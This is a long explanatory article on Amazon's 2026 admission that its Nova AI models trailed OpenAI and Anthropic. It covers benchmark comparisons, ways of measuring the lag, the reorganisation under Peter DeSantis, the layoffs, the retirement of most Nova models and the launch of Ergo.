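# Amazon's admission that its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic

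## What Peter DeSantis said in June 2026

In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's AI models, told the business broadcaster CNBC that they "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest, most demanding workloads". Frontier models are the most capable at a given time, and a workload is a job a customer gives a computer system, such as rewriting a large piece of software. DeSantis said he hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* carried both remarks on 17 June.

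Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies and sells much of Amazon's AI. Nova is Amazon's family of in-house models. The first came out in December 2024 and handled text, images and video, as Fortune (2024) reported. Nova 2 followed a year later and had attracted roughly 50,000 customers by the time of the interview. Amazon has since begun to wind down most of the family in favour of a single new effort, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* (2026). Customers rent Nova through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, through the same programming interface. Amazon therefore sells Nova alongside the models it trails, and it also owns a stake in Anthropic. Trainium is Amazon's own line of chips for training and running AI models.

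DeSantis is Amazon's Senior Vice President of AI, Silicon Development, and Quantum Computing, so he oversees both its models and its chips. Amazon says he has worked there for 27 years, was involved in the earliest days of EC2, its service for renting out computers, and had a part in its purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs. His career has mostly been in infrastructure, and he had run the models for only about six months, since a reorganisation in December 2025. The record he described to CNBC was therefore largely other people's work, which may have made it easier for him to be frank.

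### The quotation and the headline

The Next Web wrote in its headline that Amazon's models "lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic" and that Amazon "says it can catch up". In the subheading, it wrote that DeSantis hopes "to close the gap within a year". Neither line includes the words about the largest and most demanding workloads, which the article quotes in its opening paragraph. The outlet also added the names of the two rivals, as DeSantis named no one in the words it quoted.

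With the missing words restored, the admission is about the top end of the market, such as the hardest programming jobs or research problems that keep an AI system busy for hours. DeSantis could still maintain that Nova is competitive on the ordinary work that many businesses buy, such as summarising documents or answering routine questions from customers. Without those words, Amazon appears to concede that its models are worse across the board, which DeSantis didn't say. He also didn't say that Nova was competitive on ordinary work, and the qualifier isn't evidence that it was, since only test results could show that.

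The second remark changed more in the retelling. To close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, Amazon would have to match whatever those companies are selling in mid-2027, after another year of their progress. That target is demanding, and anyone could check it against test scores. Being "in the conversation" is much vaguer. An Amazon model might qualify by coming fourth or fifth in the usual rankings, or by being cheap enough for buyers to shortlist. The remark also expressed only a hope, so it committed Amazon to very little.

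The vaguer version fits Amazon's view of where the market is going. On an earnings call in October 2026, as Millward reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026), chief executive Andy Jassy predicted that within two to three years six to eight models could handle at least 95 percent of workloads. Some would stand out for reasoning or coding, others for speed or cost, and most customers would use several. If Jassy is right, Amazon can have a healthy model business with one of those six to eight models, even if it isn't the best. Jassy has an interest in this prediction because Bedrock's appeal is that it offers customers a choice of models.

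If "the coming year" means twelve months, it ends in June 2027. The Next Web noted that DeSantis gave a timeline but no benchmarks, and this is the main weakness of his statement as a forecast. His hope will clearly have failed if developers choosing a model in June 2027 don't consider Amazon's at all, but success is harder to define.

The year also looks short by DeSantis's own account. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said that anyone building a frontier-scale model invests hundreds of millions of dollars or more and decides what to build a year or more before it goes into production, according to the transcript published with the recording on the video site Dailymotion. On that schedule, Amazon would have time for about one attempt at a model built from scratch, and would have had to make the main decisions about it by roughly the time of the interview. Amazon released Ergo,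 the first model from its new effort, on 1 December 2026, a little under halfway through the one-year period. Euronews' *Amazon launches new AI model Ergo in pivot to business-first approach* (2026) covered the launch.

The admission was fairly mild, but it was newsworthy because Amazon had been freely using the word "frontier" about itself. The web page with Jassy's December 2025 memo on DeSantis's new role links to an Amazon announcement of "new frontier Nova models". The same month, Axios' *AWS makes its AI power play in Vegas* (2025) described AWS as trying to convince customers and Wall Street that it was at the AI frontier. AWS based its case on the range of models it hosted, its custom chips and its integration with the systems that companies already used. A customer could accept all of that and still think Nova second-rate. In an Amazon profile of DeSantis as its new AI head, he described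 Nova Forge, a service for customising Nova, as "allowing any business to build its own frontier model", which is too broad a use of the word for it to mean much. The phrase used in June, "the very frontier", set a stricter and more useful standard.

### Basic concepts

A language model of the kind that Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic sell is a mathematical function containing numbers called parameters, or weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts pieces of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this many times. Later rounds of training reward the model for doing tasks well. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model.

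DeSantis told the VivaTech audience that inference consists of two jobs. First, the system converts the user's prompt into a set of matrices, which takes a great deal of computation. Then it generates the answer one token (a unit of text, often part of a word) at a time. This second job needs much less computation but a lot of traffic to and from memory, because the system has to read all the model's weights for every token.

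Many recent models, however, use only some of their weights for each token. Engineers call these the active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a model with 20 billion parameters, but the chips must still hold all 400 billion in memory. So you can't tell much about what a model costs to run from its parameter count alone.

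Developers also differ in what they give customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's learned numbers, so others can download, run and modify it. Ergo is open-weight, as Moore noted in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (2026). People can use a closed model only through its maker or the maker's partners. Anthropic's Claude is closed, and companies on AWS use it through Bedrock.

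Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The pass rate, often written pass@1, is the share of tasks a model completes on a single try, so a model that solves 300 of 500 programming problems the first time has a pass rate of 60%. The choice of benchmark matters for a claim like DeSantis's because nearly every recent model scores close to the maximum on easy tasks. A shortfall on "the very largest, most demanding workloads" would show up only on hard tasks.

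### The talk at VivaTech

Nick Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed DeSantis at VivaTech on 17 June, the same day as The Next Web's article. The fair drew 180,000 people, according to *At VivaTech, AI hype gives way to harder questions* (Nolan, 2026). On stage, DeSantis talked about how far the whole industry still had to go. He didn't repeat the CNBC admission or rank Amazon's models against anyone else's.

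Amazon's write-up leads with his view that AI must improve by "a couple more orders of magnitude," or roughly a hundredfold, before it can really change how people live and work. The transcript makes clear that he meant efficiency, not intelligence. He said models had become about ten times more efficient over the previous year or two at the tasks they could do, but needed to go a good deal further before things got interesting. He wanted them to become more cost-effective and use less power. Here too, the summary omits a qualifier. Amazon's own list of takeaways doesn't specify efficiency, although the fuller quotation lower on the page does.

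When Thompson suggested tokens per watt as the measure, DeSantis objected that models differ in how much computation they use for each token and how many tokens they use to reason, so a system that needs little power per token may still need a lot per answer. He cared about the power needed for each useful piece of work. His figures for the industry's past improvement were inconsistent, with several orders of magnitude at one point and one at another. He expected several more over the next couple of years, from better hardware, better models and more careful use of them.

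Jassy made a similar complaint in October, on a podcast of the investment firm a16z. He said inference had become cheaper but was still "an order of magnitude too expensive", according to *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Businesses would hesitate to rewrite their existing software to use AI chips, he said, while the difference in running costs was so large. Jassy's factor of ten is much smaller than DeSantis's factor of a hundred, so neither number looks like a careful estimate, but both executives agree that cost is holding back a lot of demand.

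DeSantis also said that AI would need new architectures, or basic model designs. Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that computes how each token in a passage relates to the others. He called the transformer "a very durable architecture" and said that Amazon was researching ways to improve it. But he thought transformers were only part of what AI would need, and gave conversation as an example. People nod, interrupt and gesture as they talk, while current systems treat speech, vision and text as more or less separate functions. To keep up with a person, he said, a model would have to respond on a "40-millisecond clock", or 25 times a second. He didn't say what the new design would look like or who would find it.

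DeSantis also said that chips and models should be designed together, so that each team knows in advance what the other is planning. Amazon put both teams under him partly to make this possible.

Saying that the race has barely started suits a company that is behind, so the talk deserves some skepticism. The argument still has some force. If the cost of useful work has to fall a hundredfold, and if the way people talk to computers needs designs that nobody has yet perfected, then the current leaders still have a lot to do, and a company that makes its own chips has one more way to cut costs. But the shortcoming DeSantis had conceded to CNBC was performance on the hardest work, not high cost. Amazon could make a model that is very cheap to run and still well short of the frontier.

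The Next Web reported that Amazon's plan to catch up drew on two advantages, its custom chips and proprietary training data from its retail and logistics operations. It also mentioned the scale of the company's cloud and engineering. The article paraphrased DeSantis on all of this without quoting him. His VivaTech talk supports the part about chips, which took up much of the conversation. He did not mention Amazon's retail or logistics data on stage, so the paraphrase is the only source for that part of the plan. The Next Web left open whether chips and data could make up for the several-year head start of laboratories that had already spent billions on training.

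## How far behind Amazon's models were

On one widely followed independent index, Amazon's best model in June 2026 scored about the same as a model OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The 14-month gap is a rough estimate, and other measures show a larger or smaller one.

### Three measures of a gap

A score difference is the leader's result on a test minus the follower's. It's easy to calculate, but the same difference can represent different amounts of progress. Going from 90% to 95% on an easy test may take less progress than going from 5% to 10% on a hard one. Rank is the follower's place in a list of models from best to worst. It may matter most to a buyer drawing up a shortlist, but a small change in score can move a model several places when many models score nearly the same, and a model's rank falls when enough competitors release better ones.

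Time lag is today's date minus the date when a leading model first reached the trailing model's present score. If the trailing model now scores *s*, and *T(s)* is the date when a leading model first scored at least *s*, then the lag on date *t* is

*L = t − T(s)*

The lag is measured in months, whatever the test. It doesn't predict how long the company behind will need to catch up, which depends on how fast both companies improve from now on.

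Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores on about ten benchmarks. LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) reproduces version 4.0 of the index as of 31 May 2026, with 201 entries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is first with 61, 25 points ahead of Amazon's strongest model, Nova 2 Pro, which has 36. Nova 2 Pro ranks 64th, although many of the entries above it are the same few models at different settings. Sixteen other developers have at least one entry above 36, so Amazon ranks seventeenth among developers.

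The time lag can be measured from the release of the earliest leading model to score at least 36. That model is OpenAI's o3, which scores 38. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates its release to 16 April 2025, 14 months before DeSantis spoke on 17 June 2026. Version 4.0 of the index dates only from January 2026, after o3's release, but the comparison is fair because Artificial Analysis tested o3 on the newer benchmarks.

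The true lag could be a few months longer or shorter. It would be longer if one of the older models missing from LMLearning's list reached 36 before o3 did. A few of the list's rows are also mislabelled. One gives Nova 2 Omni 45 points, but LabIndex's *Amazon Nova 2* gives it 28 at most. The two sources do agree on Nova 2 Pro. The lag could be shorter because Artificial Analysis tested Nova 2 Pro only up to its medium reasoning setting. The smaller Nova 2 Lite gained five points between medium and high, and a similar gain would put Nova 2 Pro at 41, ahead of o3.

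### Index versions and the leaders of June 2026

The example uses one version of the index because scores from different versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis replaces tests once the best models have nearly mastered them. For version 4.0, it dropped MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming), according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Top scores on the first two had reached 90% and 97%, and the questions may have been in some models' training data. The replacements cover office work, factual recall with a penalty for wrong answers, and unpublished physics problems. The highest score on the index fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*.

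Nova 2 Pro's score fell from 62 on the old version of the benchmark to 36 on the new one, though the model had not changed. Comparing its 62 from December 2025 with Claude Opus 4.8's 61 from May 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that Amazon had the best model in the world.

A conversion factor wouldn't make scores from different versions comparable, because new tests affect each model differently. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1 on 16 June, the day before DeSantis's interview, the leading models lost between 5 and 11 points.

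| Model | Developer | Version 4.0 (31 May) | Version 4.1 (16 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 64.9 (9 June) | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 57 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 54 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 52 | 44 |
| Nova 2 Pro | Amazon | 36 | not given |

Fable 5 was the best model when DeSantis spoke, but nobody could buy it. Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked it first at its launch on 9 June, nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. It became unavailable within days, after what The Next Web called a US government crackdown. That left Opus 4.8 as the strongest model on sale, with GPT-5.5 a point behind. Amazon also trailed two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 16 to 18 points on version 4.0.

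Version 4.1 was probably less favorable to Nova 2 Pro than version 4.0, because Artificial Analysis removed a test of following instructions and replaced a telephone-support test with a banking one. Nova 2 Pro had achieved two of its best results on the discontinued tests. By November 2026, the index had reached version 5.0.1, and none of the ten tests in version 4.0 remained in its original form. Anyone who wants to judge DeSantis's hope in June 2027 will therefore need scores for Amazon's model and its rivals from the same version.

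### The Nova record

Amazon released its first Nova models in December 2024. Micro, the cheapest, handled only text. Lite and Pro could also read images and video, while Canvas made images and Reel made video. Goldman (2024), in *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan*, reported Amazon's claim that the models were 75% cheaper than the top competing models and as good or better on many tests, though not all.

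Independent figures for that first generation are worse, though uncertain. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Nova Pro scores 123.9. The original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126.2. By that estimate, Nova Pro was about 21 months behind when it came out. But Epoch's 90% range for Nova Pro runs from 111 to 127, and a score of 127 would put the lag at only eight months.

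*Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices* described Nova Premier as the most capable model of the line and due in early 2025. It was released in April. In its technical report, Amazon compared Premier with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI released o3 the same month as Premier, and on version 4.0 of the index, o3 has 38 points and Premier has 19.

Much of that difference probably came from reasoning, or training a model to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Amazon had nothing comparable until December 2025, 15 months later, when it released Nova 2. The effect was largest in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, Premier scored 17.3% and Nova 2 Pro 92.3%, according to Amazon's Nova 2 technical report. Even Nova 2 Lite beat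 Premier at multi-step problems, at a seventh of the cost.

Nova 2 was a big improvement on Amazon's earlier models. *Amazon Steps Forward*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, took it as a sign that Amazon was serious about closing the gap, but said its models had lagged. (Ng sits on Amazon's board, as the article disclosed.) As the launch conference opened, Axios wrote that Amazon still had no flagship directly comparable to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

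### Amazon's comparisons and the independent scores

Amazon's own numbers suggest that Nova 2 Pro was close to parity with its rivals. In its launch announcement, Amazon counted the model as equal to or better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 on 8 of 16 and Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 18. (*Amazon Steps Forward* swaps the GPT-5.1 and Gemini figures.) The tables in the technical report match the counts for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but show nine wins over Sonnet, not ten. On the then-current version of the Intelligence Index, however, Nova 2 Pro scored 62 to Gemini 3 Pro's 73.

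Amazon doesn't seem to have inflated its results. Where it and Artificial Analysis report the same test, the figures are close:

| Test | Amazon | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 80.2% | 79.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 92.3% | 89.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 81.4% | 78.5% |
| Competition programming (LiveCodeBench) | 74.6% | 73.0% |

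Most of the disagreement comes from which tests Amazon picked and how it tallied the results. Against GPT-5.1, Nova 2 Pro did better at following instructions, telephone and retail support, calling software tools, reading documents and finding the right spot on a computer screen. It did worse on general knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning about images and all three software engineering tests. Amazon's list didn't include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which Nova 2 Pro got 9.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview*. Fable 5 got 53% on it six months later. Nova 2 Pro also solved none of the research physics problems in the CritPt test, although that was common at the time, and the leading model in January 2026 had solved less than 12%.

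Counting wins also ignores their size. Nova 2 Pro beat GPT-5.1 on retail support by 77.7 to 77.5, and in a count that cancels out its 12.5-point loss on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. A count can also hide large wins. Amazon won the screen test by 88.1 to 28.5, though it ran GPT-5.1's side of that test itself.

The choice of rivals also made Nova 2 look better, because Amazon left out Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, eight days before Nova 2 launched, so Amazon may not have had time to include it.

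### Keeping up with a moving frontier

When Amazon launched Nova 2 Pro on 2 December 2025, o3 was seven and a half months old. By the time DeSantis spoke, o3 was 14 months old and Nova 2 Pro still had the same score. The score difference grew as well. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with a score of 51, 15 points above Nova 2 Pro. By the end of May, Opus 4.8 was 25 points ahead of Nova 2 Pro, and in June Fable 5 was 29 points ahead.

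If Amazon spent the year to June 2027 building a model that matched Opus 4.8, it would have improved hugely on Nova 2 Pro but would still be more than a year behind, because Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026. Its lag would have shrunk by only a month or two. To catch up with the leaders by then, Amazon would have to make about 26 months of their progress in 12.

Models improved a lot in those months. Epoch AI's frontier score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. It rose by 15 points from o3 to Fable 5, nearly as much as from the original GPT-4 to o1, which OpenAI released 21 months after GPT-4.

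METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (November 2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. That is about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase, per year. At that rate, a follower that stays one year behind the leader can do tasks only about a tenth as long.

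Suppose the leader can do ten-hour tasks and the follower can do one-hour tasks. A year later, if the lag holds, the leader can do 100-hour tasks and the follower ten-hour tasks. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from 9 hours to 90, so there is more work that only the leader can do. To customers, the follower may seem to be falling further behind even though the lag hasn't changed.

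For a 14-month lag, the same calculation gives a factor of about 15. This assumes that Nova's lag on the Intelligence Index carries over to METR's tasks, which may not be true, and that the recent pace applied throughout. METR put the best models at about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is a doubling roughly every four months, which makes the factor for a one-year lag closer to seven than ten, although the tasks changed between the two estimates.

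Not every company behind the leaders trails by as much as Amazon. At the end of May, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had a score of 54 on version 4.0, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which was released on 5 February. Moonshot was therefore about four months behind, while Amazon was more than a year behind.

### The case for Nova

These results partly support DeSantis's qualifier about the largest and most demanding workloads. Nova 2 Pro did worst in research physics, expert-level questions and difficult programming, which most businesses rarely need, and some of its best results were in everyday jobs. In the telephone-support test, a second AI model acts as a customer with a broken mobile service, and the model under test passes if the service works at the end. Nova 2 Pro passed 92.7% of the time, which tied it for first place in December 2025, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5.1. A company that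 wanted to automate a help line could reasonably have picked Nova on that evidence, at least for a trial.

It could also have saved money. Nova 2 Lite costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of Opus 4.8's output price. On its high reasoning setting, Lite scored 35 on version 4.0, one point below Nova 2 Pro, at about a quarter of Pro's price per token. That made Lite a better argument for Amazon than Pro, which was available only as a preview. Pro's prices were also ordinary, at $1.25 for input and $10 for output, compared with medians of $2 and $10 for similar models.

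Amazon's strategy from the beginning was to compete on price. Goldman cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who thought Amazon was betting that AI would become a commodity, as computing power had. She also reports the objection that reliable applications depend more on a model's performance than on its price.

Some evidence supports that objection, even for fairly ordinary work. In the GDPval-AA test, models produce documents, spreadsheets and other files for 44 occupations, and judges compare the results in pairs without knowing which model made them. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead normally means odds of about ten to one. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Nova 2 Pro at 480 and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released five weeks after DeSantis's interview, at 1730. With a gap that large, judges would prefer the Claude file nearly every time. Answering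 a customer's routine question is evidently much easier than producing a finished spreadsheet, so Nova's good results on the first are weak evidence of how well it does the second.

Nova also had competition from other low-priced models. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis put the average cost of one task in its index at $1.78 for Opus 4.8, $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model had scored 52 on version 4.0 of the index, 16 points above Nova 2 Pro. Amazon could undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, but customers who cared mainly about cost and were willing to use a Chinese model had a more capable option.

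## The teams that build Amazon's models, and the cut to a single effort

Amazon's Nova models were built by a department called the AGI organisation, which was formed in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person at almost any mental task. Rohit Prasad, who ran the department, told the Seattle technology site GeekWire that Silicon Valley tended to treat AGI as "some kind of a god power". He aimed instead for "generally intelligent systems that you can specialize for your purpose", and his staff made models for businesses to rent and adapt.

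### Prasad's organisation and the San Francisco lab

Prasad joined Amazon in 2013, in the early days of its voice assistant, Alexa, and became Alexa's head scientist. Amazon put him in charge of AGI in mid-2023, when it was scrambling to build a language model that could compete with ChatGPT and revive Alexa. Nearly all of the new group's leaders had also come from Alexa, according to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025). The article cites an earlier Fortune investigation, based on accounts from more than a dozen people who had worked on Alexa, which concluded that Amazon had wasted its chance to dominate AI. One reason was a shortage of adequate data, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that Amazon's data will now help it catch up.

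In 2024 Amazon brought in outside researchers through two deals that stopped short of buying their companies. In June it hired David Luan, the chief executive of a startup called Adept, along with four other co-founders and some of the staff, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported. It also licensed Adept's technology, while Adept carried on with its remaining employees. Luan had run research and engineering at OpenAI for three years and led Google's work on large language models. Amazon made a similar deal with Covariant, a robotics startup, and so gained its co-founder Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. (Several later articles call the Covariant deal an acquisition, but Amazon licensed the technology and hired the team.)

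Adept specialised in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking and typing in a web browser. In December 2024 Amazon set up a lab in San Francisco around several dozen of the Adept hires, with Luan in charge. Amazon said the lab would initially focus on agents that could act "in the digital and physical worlds". The lab's first major release was Nova Act, a browser agent that Amazon unveiled in March 2025 and made generally available that December.

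The lab was officially called the AGI SF Lab, but its published work was narrower than Amazon's attempt to build the most capable model. Its main product, Nova Act, now runs on a customised version of Nova 2 Lite, a general-purpose model of the kind that other teams in the AGI organisation were building.

### The reorganisation of December 2025

On 17 December 2025, two weeks after Nova 2 launched, Jassy told employees that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. DeSantis would run a new organisation combining the AGI teams with chip development and quantum computing, and would report directly to Jassy.

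In the memo, which Amazon published the same day, Jassy gave two reasons. He wrote that Amazon often starts a business wherever a customer first needs it and later reconsiders where it belongs. He also cited "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure", without giving an example. He didn't say that Nova was behind. He credited Prasad with "twelve state-of-the-art foundation models", but executives rarely criticise a departing colleague in a memo to the whole company, so the praise is weak evidence of the models' quality.

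DeSantis led EC2 at its launch in 2006. He had managed the chip designers since Amazon bought their company, Annapurna Labs, in 2015, a decade before the model researchers joined him. He took over AWS's data centres and networks in 2016 and added most of its basic services, including computing, storage and databases, in 2021. The cloud business stayed under AWS chief executive Matt Garman, who kept separate groups for AI services and for agents, so the people who sell models to customers still reported to him rather than to DeSantis.

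Abbeel took over what the memo calls "our frontier model research team (the team that builds the base model)". A base model comes from the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A weak base model limits what the later stages can achieve, so Abbeel had the most important part of the work of catching up. He was known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and on models that control robots. He also continued to work with Amazon's robotics team.

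By July 2026 the press was calling the group Frontier Model Research (FMR) and describing it as a new effort. The "our" in Jassy's memo suggests that at least part of the team already existed in December, so he may have given it a new leader and a higher priority rather than creating it from scratch.

*Amazon takes aim at giants in bet on cheaper AI* (Fried, 2026) reports that Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, said Ergo was the first model from a "production line" that Amazon had begun building roughly 11 months before the model's release on 1 December 2026. That puts the start of work on the new generation of models around the beginning of January 2026, a couple of weeks after the memo and more than five months before DeSantis spoke to CNBC. His hope of joining the conversation about leading models therefore concerned a project his staff had already started. Wood's date is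 approximate and refers to the production line as a whole, so Ergo's own training may have started later.

### Departures and layoffs

Luan left in February 2026, less than two years after he arrived. He wrote that he had opportunities to take on more at Amazon but that, "with AGI so close", he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. Amazon still had Nova Act, but four of the five Adept co-founders it had hired to build agents had now left, GeekWire found from their LinkedIn profiles. Erich Elsen had stayed four months, and Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye about a year each.

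On 22 July, Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs across the AGI organisation. *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (Bensinger, 2026) described the layoffs as the latest in a series of smaller reductions since January, when Amazon cut 16,000 jobs company-wide. Some of the July cuts may therefore have had more to do with general cost-cutting than with Amazon's plans for AI.

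The same week, the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon was closing the San Francisco lab. On 28 July, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of Nova and that a new flagship model would appear at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. Many outlets repeated both stories, often without distinguishing what Amazon had confirmed from what the reporters' sources had said.

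| Subject | Amazon's own statements and notices | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Amazon cut some roles in parts of the AGI organisation | Employees in the AGI data services and information groups wrote on online forums that the cuts had affected them |
| San Francisco | Amazon closed its AGI site there, and frontier research continued under Abbeel | The Information put the team's peak size at about 80 |
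| Nova Premier, Canvas and Reel | AWS set end dates in September 2026 | Business Insider's sources said Amazon was maintaining them but no longer giving them priority |
| Nova 2 Omni | Amazon announced no end date | Business Insider's sources said the same of Omni |
| New flagship model | Amazon was investing in "the next generation of frontier model research" | Business Insider's sources expected a debut at re:Invent, possibly under the Nova name |

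Amazon's confirmation was narrower than some headlines. Its spokesperson told GeekWire that the San Francisco site was closing but that the frontier model research lab would continue. In February, CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* had described Luan's group as working in both San Francisco and Boston. The closure ended the lab in its original form, but it doesn't show that Amazon dismissed everyone who worked on agents. Amazon let affected employees look for other jobs in the company and kept selling Nova Act.

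### The end of most Nova models

Amazon had begun to retire some of the Nova models well before the reports in July. AWS's *Model lifecycle* shows that Premier and the first version of Sonic, a speech model, became "Legacy" models in Bedrock on 13 March 2026, and Canvas and Reel did on 30 March. Existing customers can use a Legacy model until a set date, but new customers can't start using it, and nobody can begin a new job to customise it.

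When DeSantis conceded in June that Amazon's models hadn't been at the very frontier, Premier was only 14 months old but had already been closed to new customers for three months. Amazon had little to lose by admitting this because it was already replacing the product line.

Business Insider's sources said that Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel were in "KTLO" ("keep the lights on") mode, a software term for maintaining a product with little further development. Omni's demotion was the most surprising, because Amazon had introduced it in preview only the previous December. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) noted that KTLO status didn't confirm that Omni would be shut down, and that Amazon had published no end date for it.

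Retiring a model is normal. AWS marked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as Legacy in April 2026, with an end date in October. But Anthropic had newer Claude models to offer, while Amazon had no new image or video generator to replace Canvas and Reel. Customers using those two had to choose another company's model and change their software themselves, since AWS doesn't move applications automatically.

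The loss of Premier also affected the smaller models. Amazon had promoted it as a teacher for distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a version of Nova Pro distilled from Premier was 20% more accurate at calling other software than the ordinary Nova Pro, with the same speed and cost. A company that wants good cheap models therefore has a reason to build an excellent expensive one, even if few customers pay to use it directly.

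By late October, Amazon was advertising Nova Micro, Nova 2 Lite, Nova Pro, Nova 2.5 Sonic and a search model that converts text, images and other material into comparable sets of numbers. It also kept Nova Act and Nova Forge. It did not list Omni or Nova 2 Pro, the latter being its best performer on the Intelligence Index. Amazon called Nova Pro its most capable multimodal model, meaning one that handles images and video as well as text. This was apparently the original Pro from December 2024, because Amazon gave a version number for Nova 2 Lite but not for Pro. If so, Amazon's top advertised model was almost two years old shortly before Ergo came out.

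Amazon kept improving at least one specialised model, its speech model, while most of the attention went to Abbeel's team. Business Insider's sources had said that Nova 2 Sonic would stay, and by October Amazon had a newer version with better reasoning.

Canvas, Reel and the first Sonic shut down in September, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* states that requests to them now fail. It is less clear whether Premier has shut down, because it appears neither among the models that have ended nor among those scheduled to end, while AWS's *Nova Premier* still labels it Legacy with an end date of 14 September.

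### Retreat or concentration

The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* treated the closure of the San Francisco lab as a surrender, saying that Amazon had "stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself" and would make its money by selling infrastructure and other companies' AI. Wilkins (2026), *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, was harsher, at least in its headline. There was a reasonable case for this view in July, when Prasad and Luan had both gone, Amazon was cutting staff, and its best models were well behind. AWS was also spending $1 billion on a programme to place engineers with customers to help them build agents, which suggested that Amazon saw more profit in getting companies to use AI than in inventing it.

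Amazon said it was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers", an explanation general enough to fit almost any layoff. Business Insider's unnamed sources were more specific. According to 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, they said DeSantis wanted to concentrate engineers and computing power on a few highly competitive models instead of maintaining a wide range for text, images and video.

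Focusing on a single model makes sense because a chip that is training a video generator can't train a language model at the same time. If five projects of equal size share a fixed supply of chips, each has a fifth of what a single project could use. Five respectable models may also be worth less to Amazon than one that customers would choose over Claude or GPT for some of their work. But Amazon has less to fall back on if the one model disappoints.

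Even at the time, the reporting didn't fit well with the claim that Amazon had given up. Constantin's 30 July article for The Next Web on the end of most Nova models called the change a retreat but also described a bet on "one genuinely competitive foundation model". The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* drew the more natural conclusion that Amazon would keep competing.

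Later events have supported The Decoder. FMR released Ergo at re:Invent, as Business Insider's sources had predicted, though without the Nova name, and Wood told Fried that Amazon had "high ambition for Ergo itself and future models". Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as a model for agents and software development, so the main model now covers the kind of work that Luan's lab did. The word "retreat" does fit images and video, where Amazon shut down its generators and had listed no successors by October.

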